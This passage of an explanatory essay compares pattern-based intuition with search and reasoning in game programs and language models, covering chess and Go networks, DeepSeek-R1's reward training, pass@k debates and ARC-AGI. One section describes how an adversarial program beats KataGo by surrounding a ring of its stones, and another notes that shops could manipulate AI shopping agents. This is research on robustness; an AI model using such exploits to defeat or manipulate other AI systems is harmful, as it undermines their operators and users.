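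Jones had expected computing during play to be much more effective, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might arise. More training may therefore be the better choice for a program that will play millions of games, and more search may be better for a single important game.

Jones's results are evidence against a difference in kind between the trained network and search. His programs improved smoothly as he gave them more computing, with no sudden jump that might have marked a new ability. Within the range he tested, more training could achieve the same results as search. But perfect play is possible for a program on a 9 × 9 Hex board, so a network's improvement has a fixed and fairly close limit. Jones also warns that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex.

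Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found regular gains in Connect Four and Pentago but caution that the pattern may not hold for larger games, so it may not hold for Go. In Hex, ten times as much training added about 500 Elo points. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's network would need about 18,000 times as much training to gain 2,130 points without search. The network would probably also have to be larger, since AlphaGo Zero improved very little late in its training. Even if training could replace search in principle, it might require far too much computation in practice.

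### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to put as much of a search as possible into a network. They took 10 million human chess games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that relies on search, evaluate every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

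They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the evaluations. The largest had 270 million weights. Given a position and a possible move, it estimates the chance of winning. The program plays the legal move with the highest estimate, without working out how the opponent might reply.

Against humans on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the evaluations. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had been in its training data. The same version of Stockfish solved 99.8%.

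The network had trouble finishing games it was winning. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every position with a forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate was three moves away or 30. The network could therefore start on one winning plan, switch to another and make no progress. To prevent this, the researchers had the program use Stockfish whenever the five best moves all had estimates above 99%. The program with the grandmaster rating therefore had some help from search, but only in positions that were already almost won.

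Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers can approximate algorithms and are not "mere" statistical pattern recognisers. They are right that the network can't have memorised its answers, because nearly every game soon reaches a new position. But pattern detection does not require having seen the same position before. A chess master with 50,000 stored patterns can use them on a new board. Both explanations predict strong play in new positions, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out which is correct.

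A passive learner can acquire excellent intuition if something else has already done the reasoning. The network trained on Stockfish's evaluations chose none of its games and received no reward, yet it played about as well in the tournament as Leela's policy network, which had learned from self-play. AlphaGo Zero's designers had seemed to find that passive learning was weaker. They trained a network of the same design on human games, and their self-taught player was beating it within a day. The results probably differed because the human games came from amateurs, while Stockfish's evaluations came from a strong search.

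Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) continued this work in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, but aimed for playing strength instead of a faithful copy of an engine. Their network can recognise a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break. In one example, it finds the only move that draws. Calculation handles fortresses poorly because nothing decisive happens however far ahead a program looks. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also continues this work, using the newer Stockfish 17 to train a network that can produce a move for any arrangement of the board.

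### Signs of look-ahead inside a network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of future moves in Leela's policy network, which they ran without search. The network takes a position and produces move probabilities in one pass through 15 layers. At each layer it holds a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter.

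Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles. They discarded the ones a weaker network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough for these, and the ones Leela got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend heavily on the numbers it computes for h4.

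The researchers tested this by running the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece added, on which a different move was best. In a technique called activation patching, they then copied the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run and let it continue. At the tenth layer, copying the numbers for the destination of White's second move, such as h4, had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the destination of the first move and the altered square, even the most important had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

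They also found a component that often carries information from the later move's destination square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that component to zero cut the probability the network gave the right move from 50% to 18% or less. They then trained a simple program to predict White's move after next from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

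This is good evidence that a network can learn to look ahead without an engineer programming it to. The evidence covers only the selected puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Following one good line is also not search, which compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though how much it does so depends strongly on the position.

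A network can also find the right move in a middle layer and then choose a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present in the forgotten puzzles.

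In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves sacrificing a piece. The network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers altered its internal numbers to weaken its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of them. The network has learned to prefer safe moves, a habit that is usually sensible but sometimes overrides a correct calculation. People may do something similar when they stick with the wrong answer of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem after seeing the arithmetic.

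Search would correct most of these mistakes. Leela's engineers train the policy network to match the number of visits each move gets in a search, and Sandmann and colleagues report that in the forgotten puzzles nearly all the visits would go to the right move. But the calculation and the habit that overrides it are both inside the network, so the boundary between the network and the search software doesn't reliably show where pattern detection ends and planning begins.

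### Losing to a ring of stones

Go programs make one kind of mistake that search often fails to correct. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that combines a network with search much as AlphaGo Zero does. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Yet ordinary amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

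The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the resulting ring of KataGo's stones from outside. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere as if the ring were safe, until it can no longer prevent the capture of the whole ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer.

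Search doesn't solve the problem because the same network evaluates the position at the end of each line. If it wrongly rates the ring as safe in a thousand positions, averaging those estimates gives the same wrong answer. A search can discover the danger from the rules if it follows a line as far as the capture, but the attacker can keep the capture too far away until the ring is lost. More search made the attack less successful but did not stop it. In the forgotten chess puzzles, by contrast, the win is often only a few moves away, and the network's value estimate usually favours the right move.

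Tom Tseng and colleagues later tested three defences against the attack in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): training KataGo on positions constructed to show the attack, training a network repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing the usual type of network with a transformer. Some defences stopped the attacks that were already known, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the new attackers that won reliably also used some form of encirclement.

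Wang and colleagues could play an enormous number of games against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. A human champion might show weaknesses under the same conditions, so the result isn't enough to conclude that humans understand Go and programs don't. But a human player who notices the ring can work out from the rules that it is in danger by counting the empty points next to it, even if they have never met such a position. KataGo has the rules too, but its search has no procedure for stopping to check a judgement that the network keeps getting wrong.

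### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played the 37th move on the fifth line from the edge. Players at that stage usually prefer the third or fourth line, and professional commentators at first wondered whether the move was a mistake. According to its developers, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

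A program that only imitated people would almost never have played it. Even with search, the selection rule made it unlikely. If the prior was 0.0001 and c was 1.5, an unvisited move would get a bonus of 1.5 × 0.0001 × 40 = 0.006 after 1,600 visits to other moves, and only 0.15 after a million. The search would try the move early only if the familiar moves were turning out badly. These numbers are only a guide, because AlphaGo adjusted the network's probabilities before using them as priors.

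A low prior can also make the program overlook a good move. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move was unexpected. AlphaGo's developers said the program had also given it a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly and lost its only game of the match.

Move 37 is evidence that a program trained on human games can go beyond them, but AlphaGo's win in that one game doesn't prove that the move was especially good. Search alone doesn't explain the move, because the value network had learned from games AlphaGo played against itself.

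AlphaGo Zero provides better evidence. It rediscovered standard professional sequences of corner moves, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. It predicted 49% of professional moves, against 54% for the network trained on human games, but played much better. Beginners soon learn about ladders, a series of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

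AlphaGo Zero could go so far beyond human practice because it could judge its new moves without a person, by playing a game to the end and using the rules to count the score.

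## Language models: what prediction teaches and what reward adds

AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from its own games and their results. Developers of language models instead start by training a network to predict text that people wrote, and may then reward it for getting answers right. A base model is a network that has had only the first stage of training. This training is passive in the strict sense, because the network doesn't choose the text and gets no reward for acting.

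Many people conclude that such training can produce intuition but not reason. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as pattern recognisers that work only in familiar domains. It contrasts them with reasoning and rule-based programs, which can handle new situations and "what if" questions. The April 2026 revision keeps this contrast, although the paper uses the labels System 1 and System 2 only as metaphors.

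The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues more precisely that a system that only fits observed data can't reason about actions and experiments. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients. Of 100 patients who take it, 30 die, and of 100 who don't, 10 die. A program trained on the records will correctly predict more deaths among patients who take the drug, but it can't tell from those numbers whether giving the drug to the next patient would help. To find out, somebody has to run an experiment in which how ill patients are doesn't affect who gets the drug.

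### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) accept that somebody has to do the experiment, but ask whether a program could learn how to experiment just by studying records of earlier experiments. They compare this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook.

They began with an artificial world of five variables, A to E. In each episode, a computer linked the variables at random, so that changing one might raise or lower others. The learner could set one variable at a time and see what happened to the rest. After five steps, it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and had to use what it had found to pursue it.

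During training, the learner only learned to predict the actions of an expert program, which set each variable in turn, worked out the links and then took the best action for the goal. Lampinen and colleagues left out of training every world in which D affected E, even indirectly, then tested the learner in worlds where D had the strongest influence on E. A program that had only stored which variables usually affect E would have ignored D. The learner got close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E.

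A harder version had ten variables, and a signal marked the five that mattered in each episode. After training, the learner experimented on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination before.

This behaviour changed when the link between action and outcome changed, which meets one of psychologists' tests for goal-directed action. The learner had received no reward during training and had not influenced its data. Passive learning can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour, at least in a small artificial world, so the popular claim that the two are opposites is wrong.

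Lampinen and colleagues explain that passive data can contain more than observed correlations. Their data included an expert's interventions and the results. Ordinary text also describes interventions and their results, as in scientific papers and programmers' accounts of finding a bug. People wrote much of this text while pursuing goals or describing others who did. The next sentence of a story about mending a lamp is easier to predict if you keep track of what the person wants and has already ruled out. For example, if a new bulb doesn't light, the story will probably turn to the fuse.

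They also tested Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 with 70 billion weights, which had only learned to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which objects earned a reward. It could first change an object's features and see whether picking that object up earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could apply the strategy when the third property determined it, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. A base model can thus have a useful ability that it shows only with a suitable prompt.

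Imitation also has weaknesses. An expert who rarely makes mistakes provides few examples of how to recover from them. If a learner errs on 1% of its steps, it has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps, and an error may put it in a situation the expert never faced. Lampinen and colleagues say that people, animals and programs can often learn much more efficiently by acting. The artificial worlds in their study were also tiny, and the learner had exactly the inputs and actions it needed. Language models have become much better at using tools since 2023, but developers now often add training with reward, so the success of current products doesn't show what prediction alone can teach.

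### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 but published little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of its own model, R1, in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with 671 billion weights, which had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. They first made a version called R1-Zero, using no human examples of reasoning in this second stage. Its training repeated four steps:

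1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task. The prompt asks it to write out its reasoning before its answer.
2. The model writes 16 answers. They differ because it picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
3. A program checks each answer by comparing it with the correct one or running the code on test cases. A right answer earns a reward, and so does following the required format.
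4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the better answers become more likely and the tokens in the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose that in a group of eight answers, two are right and earn 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. This is essentially the rule for the car that learned from its own trips, with the group's mean as the baseline and an added division by the standard deviation to put all problems on the same scale. Two other terms in the formula limit how far the model's probabilities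 can move in one update and how far they can drift from those of an earlier copy.

A rare success has a large effect. If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87. But if all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will produce at least one right answer in 28% of groups of 16. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, the share falls to 0.16%. So this method mostly builds on what the model already does occasionally.

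In each round of training, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which came to about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 rounds. Guo and colleagues tracked its progress on the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When they took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, it scored 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The finished R1, which also learned from selected examples and from rewards for helpfulness, scored 79.8%.

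R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer during training, to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The training did not directly reward these habits or the validity of each step. A correct answer reached by luck after a faulty argument received the same reward as one with a proof, so the training rewarded success at a goal and encouraged logic only as far as it helped reach that goal.

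The steps were also sometimes hard for people to follow, because R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues later added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the results slightly worse. Reasoning that helps a model reach the right answer may not be easy for a person to check.

R1 has no value network. The usual alternative to DeepSeek's rule does train one, often about as large as the language model itself, but it is hard to predict from half a chain of thought whether the answer will be right. R1 also has no separate search software, so it compares alternatives only by writing them down one after another. According to Guo and colleagues, it generally writes less on easy problems but sometimes still reasons at great length about simple questions. Reasoning at length can thus become something like a habit, which continues when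 it no longer serves the goal.

### Why writing out steps helps

A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. Sutskever's argument about what people can do in a fraction of a second relied on a similar limit. A chain of thought allows more steps, because what the model has written becomes input for another pass through the layers. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, and then add them to get 408.

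Some of the benefit may not depend on the content of the steps. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) put rows of meaningless characters, such as full stops, just before a model's answer, which gave the network more positions at which to compute. Accuracy rose by as much as 12.4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights. Larger models gained much less, and very long rows made nearly all of them worse. Jang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which replacing a chain of thought with dots lowered performance, so the content matters too.

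Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried giving a model a separate module for slow thinking. In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, they joined a small language model to a second network that sent it messages in numbers instead of words. They compared the pair with a single network that had the same number of extra positions for computing. On school mathematics and logic problems, the single network nearly matched the best version of the pair, and both did much worse on number puzzles as the puzzles grew. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the second network mostly added computation. Their models had at most 0.6 billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about large models, but it fits Bengio's view that two kinds of thinking don't require two kinds of machinery.

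### Did reward create the ability?

R1-Zero's score on the AIME problems rose fivefold, but the base model already solved some of them. Reward may have taught R1-Zero to solve problems that were beyond the base model, or it may have made the model more reliable at something it could already do. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k. A model gets k tries at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one try is right. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

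pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. After training with reward, it has a 60% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Tries per problem (k) | Base model | After training with reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

With one try per problem, the trained model solves 21 times as many problems as the base model. With 256 tries, the base model solves nearly all of them, while the trained model solves at most 70%.

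*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in real models. It compares base models of up to 32 billion weights with reward-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, though the starting models for programming and pictures had already had some further training. The reward-trained versions did better with one try, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 tries.

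A model with many tries can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to some of the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its tries. For 24 of them, it had written at least one valid chain of thought. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, since random code almost never passes every test.

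Yue and colleagues then checked how likely the base model was to write the rewarded model's answers. They resembled the answers the base model was already most likely to write. The check covered only two problems, but it agrees with their other results. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell. The model had become more accurate but less varied, a trade-off AlphaGo's developers had also seen in their policy networks.

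The results were different for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to predict chains of thought written by a stronger one. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. So in these experiments distillation, which is passive learning, extended what a model could solve and reward did not, the opposite of what the popular claim implies. Like the chess network that learned from Stockfish, the smaller model had a strong teacher.

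### Replies to Yue

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods, and other researchers soon argued that the training had been too short. *ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, claims that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that follows a curriculum, usually from easier to harder problems.

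There is good reason to expect this could work. A model that solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost never get a reward for it. But practice on easier problems might raise its success rate on the hard one to one in 20, and then more than half of all groups of 16 attempts would contain a right answer to reinforce. Reward could gradually lead a model to solutions that the base model would almost never have found.

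Two studies from 2026 support a position in between. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after training with reward. Given 64 random tries at each problem, the base model solved all 29, and about a quarter of its first tries were right. Much of the apparent improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format. Yet when the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to stop, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under their lenient marking. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

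*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment, because the researchers controlled which strategies the models were taught. Some models learned to solve artificial problems only by working forwards, others only by working backwards, and a third group by choosing between the two at random. Each strategy suited a different type of problem. After training with reward, all the models could apply a strategy they had been taught to problems longer than those in their examples. The models with both strategies also learned which to use. The models with one strategy hardly improved on the type of problem it didn't suit, and levelled off at about 50% or 60% overall. None of them developed the missing strategy.

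Constantin Venhoff and colleagues argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) that reward mostly brings out existing abilities. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with particular reasoning steps, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. They then produced these patterns artificially in a base model, at moments chosen with the help of a reasoning model. They left the base model's weights unchanged and intervened on only about 12% of the tokens, yet it made up as much as 91% of the difference between the two models on mathematics problems. However, the reasoning model still helped decide when to take each step, and deciding when to check a result or abandon an approach is a large part of reasoning well.

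Guo and colleagues' explanation of R1 is closer to Yue's than their enthusiasm about "self-evolution" suggests. They say that the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning, so it could already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones. Some of the web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

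Part of the dispute is about the word "ability". An examiner wouldn't accept that a student can do a problem if the student gets it right in one attempt out of 50 and can't tell which attempt was right. For most users, a model that goes from solving a problem 2% of the time to 60% has gained a new ability. Pass@256 is more relevant where a program can check every attempt and keep the right one, but a base model combined with such a checker is a form of search. I think the evidence so far shows that prediction supplies most of the steps and strategies, while reward teaches a model to choose among them and carry them further. It doesn't rule out reward teaching a new strategy, since AlphaGo Zero learned all of its strategies from reward, over millions of games.

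### The Illusion of Thinking

If reasoning models have learned a general method, they should be able to keep applying it as a problem gets longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), with puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need seven moves and ten need 1,023.

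The researchers compared models from early 2025, including R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with versions that didn't reason at length. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed completely on the hardest. As the reasoning models neared failure, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

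Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the longest solutions needed more tokens than the models could write. At ten tokens per move, listing every move for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river, had no solution, so the models could only fail. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked.

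The impossible puzzles were a plain error. A model that writes a correct program certainly has the method in some form, but it may be recalling the program instead of working it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. The token limit also doesn't explain why models failed at ten disks, since 1,023 moves would take only about 10,000 tokens. Small errors may explain that better, because a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves in only 36% of its attempts. People would also make mistakes in a list that long, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't reason.

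Another result is harder to explain by puzzle length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that it had seen few examples of the longer river crossings in training. If they are right, a reasoning model's success depended partly on familiarity with the puzzle, as an expert's intuition does. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their results don't show how long a puzzle models can complete in October 2026.

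### When a chain of thought makes answers worse

Whether reasoning helps depends on the task, for models as well as for people. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) looked for tasks on which a chain of thought would hurt models, starting from those on which thinking out loud is known to make people worse. One was to judge whether strings fit an artificial grammar, as Reber's participants did. On this task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, was 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. Models also did worse with a chain of thought at recognising faces and learning categories with exceptions.

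The likely reason is that these tasks depend on information that is hard to put into words. A string may look right because of many small statistical regularities, and a model that tries to state a rule will probably choose one that is too simple and then follow it. The result is some of the best evidence that intuition and reason differ in language models, because a general increase in computation ought to help on every task. But o1-preview and GPT-4o differ in more than whether they reason, so the chain of thought can't account for all 36.3 points. Liu and colleagues also found that some tasks on which deliberation hurts people did not show the same pattern in models, for example where people struggle because their working memory is limited.

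Both of those models date from 2024, and newer ones may have overcome this weakness. A more recent experiment suggests that extra reasoning still doesn't improve every judgement. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents shop for groceries on a simulated website. They used six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and set each agent either to reason at length or not to reason. Some agents saw a product already selected, while others saw a sign of what other shoppers had chosen.

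Agents that reasoned were less likely to accept the product already selected, an effect that appeared mainly in each company's larger model. They were also more influenced by other shoppers' choices, mainly in the smaller models. A chain of thought lets a model question the easy option, but also lets it treat a product's popularity as evidence of quality. Relying on popularity may be sensible if the other shoppers are real, but a shop could use the same information to manipulate the agent.

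Findings about models can go out of date quickly, as the bat-and-ball problem shows. Halimeh and colleagues recall that GPT-3, a model from 2020, often gave the tempting but wrong answer of 10 cents. Reasoning models generally make fewer such errors. But a correct answer to this puzzle is weak evidence of reasoning, because the solution appears in many of the texts models learn from.

### Two jumps in the record

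Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that it can compare models that took different tests. The two largest increases in the record score came in late 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, from 130.0 to 135.9 and later from 136.6 to 142.7.

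These steps of about six points are what we would expect if adding reasoning to prediction made an unusually large difference. But the size of a step also depends on when companies release their models. If OpenAI had released a half-trained version of o1 a few months earlier, the same progress would have appeared as two smaller steps. The new models may also have differed from earlier ones in their data and other training. And many of the tests in such an index have answers that a program can check, and training with reward works best on problems of that kind.

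R1-Zero gives better evidence of what reward does, because Guo and colleagues measured the same network before and after. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which can't be due to a larger network or more pretraining text. But the rise isn't clear evidence of a difference in kind, which would require problems that base models fail at any size and with any number of tries. Yue and colleagues found that base models could solve almost all the AIME problems that their rewarded versions could.

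## ARC-AGI: puzzles built to resist memorised patterns

Base models may solve so many AIME problems because their training data includes a lot of school mathematics. To find out what reasoning adds to pattern detection, researchers need problems unlike anything in that data. In 2018 and 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed a set of puzzles for this purpose, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, or ARC-AGI. Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's.

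### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argues in *Deep Learning with Python* that most tests of AI reward skill at a known task, which engineers can produce by adding training data or hand-written rules. The resulting program may still fail if the task changes slightly. Similarly, an examiner has to set a new question to find out whether a student who has memorised three years of exam questions understands the subject.

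Chollet therefore defines intelligence as a ratio, roughly

intelligence = range of new situations handled well / information used to learn how.

The information includes past experience and any built-in knowledge. Suppose Anna learns to play ten unfamiliar card games well with an hour's practice at each, while Ben needs 20 hours at each. They end up equally skilled, but Anna has learned 20 times as efficiently. By this standard AlphaGo Zero, which played millions of games against itself, is extremely skilled at Go but not very intelligent. It would rate much higher under Tegmark's definition of intelligence, the ability to accomplish complex goals.

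ARC-AGI limits the information a player can use. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with. But nobody controls what a language model has read before the test, which is usually far more than a person could read. A high score therefore shows that the model can handle new puzzles, the top half of Chollet's ratio, but not that it learned efficiently.

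### Similarity and structure

Abstraction means picking out what several cases have in common, and Chollet distinguishes two ways of doing it, one of which relies on similarity. Somebody who finds many beetles in a garden can group those that look alike and form a typical example, or prototype, of each group. A new beetle then goes in the group whose prototype it most resembles. This comparison is quick and approximate, and it needs many examples to be reliable. Chollet holds that it underlies perception and intuition, and that neural networks are good at it.

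The other way relies on exact structure. A programmer may notice that two pieces of code carry out the same operations on different data, and replace both with one general function. This is slower but exact, and two examples can be enough. Chollet holds that it underlies reasoning and planning. In his example, a network needs a huge amount of data to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining to sort ten, while a few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length.

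On this account, reasoning also detects patterns, because it finds the same structure in different cases. Unlike intuition, it requires an exact match. Chollet adds that almost every task uses both kinds of abstraction. A mathematician, for example, has a vague idea of where a proof is going before writing down any steps.

Chollet proposes combining the two by using a neural network to guide a search for programs, much as AlphaGo's policy network guided its search for moves. The search needs guidance because even 100 operations can form 100⁵, or ten billion, programs of five operations.

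### One puzzle, solved twice

*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) shows one of the puzzles. Grey lines divide a grid into black regions, each with a single coloured dot at its centre. The dot's colour determines the colour that fills the region in the finished grid. Blue gives pink, red gives orange, green gives cyan and yellow gives purple. The player sees a few examples of grids before and after the change, then has to produce the finished version of a new grid.

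A system that relies on similarity compares the grid with others it has seen. If many of those had lines enclosing a coloured dot, it will correctly predict that colour fills the enclosed area. But in the most familiar version the fill is probably the same colour as the dot, which is wrong here. An answer counts only if every square is correct, so a small error rate does as much harm here as in a long Tower of Hanoi solution.

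A system that relies on structure looks for a program that turns every example input into its output. It might first try filling each region with the colour of its dot, and reject this because a region with a blue dot turns pink. A program that works is:

1. Leave the grey squares alone.
2. Find each region that the grey lines enclose.
3. Read the colour of the dot at its centre.
4. Look up that colour's partner in the examples, and fill the region with it.

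The last step also has a shortcut, because ARC-AGI's files store colours as digits. Blue, red, green and yellow are 1 to 4, and pink, orange, cyan and purple are 6 to 9, so the program can add 5. If the examples had shown only three of the four pairs, looking up the fourth colour would fail, but adding 5 would still work. A person who sees only the colours can't discover this rule, but a language model that reads the digits can.

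Joffe and Eliasmith built a solver that combines both kinds of abstraction, much as Chollet recommends. It represents objects as long lists of numbers and uses the similarity between them to guide a search for a program that solves the puzzle. On a simplified, one-dimensional set of puzzles it solved 83.1%, more than GPT-4, with a tiny fraction of the computation. On the evaluation puzzles in the original ARC-AGI it solved only 3.0%, so combining the two kinds of abstraction is not enough if the search is poorly guided or the library of operations is poor.

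### Seven years of grid puzzles

Plain language models, which answer without reasoning at length, hardly improved at the original puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Chollet estimates that developers increased the scale of these models about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, while scores rose from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3, which scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000. Estimates of human scores range from 85% to over 95%.

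This is close to the evidence needed to show that intuition and reason differ in kind, which is a task that one-step models keep failing as they grow but can do once they also reason. But OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on part of the public practice set, so the type of puzzle was not entirely new. Reasoning was also not the only method that helped. All the top entries in a 2024 competition adapted to each puzzle during the test, and some did this through test-time training, in which a program adjusts the network's weights to fit the puzzle's few examples. This is ordinary pattern learning, done quickly on very little data. So plain models lacked a way to adapt to a new puzzle, and reasoning is one of at least two ways to provide it.

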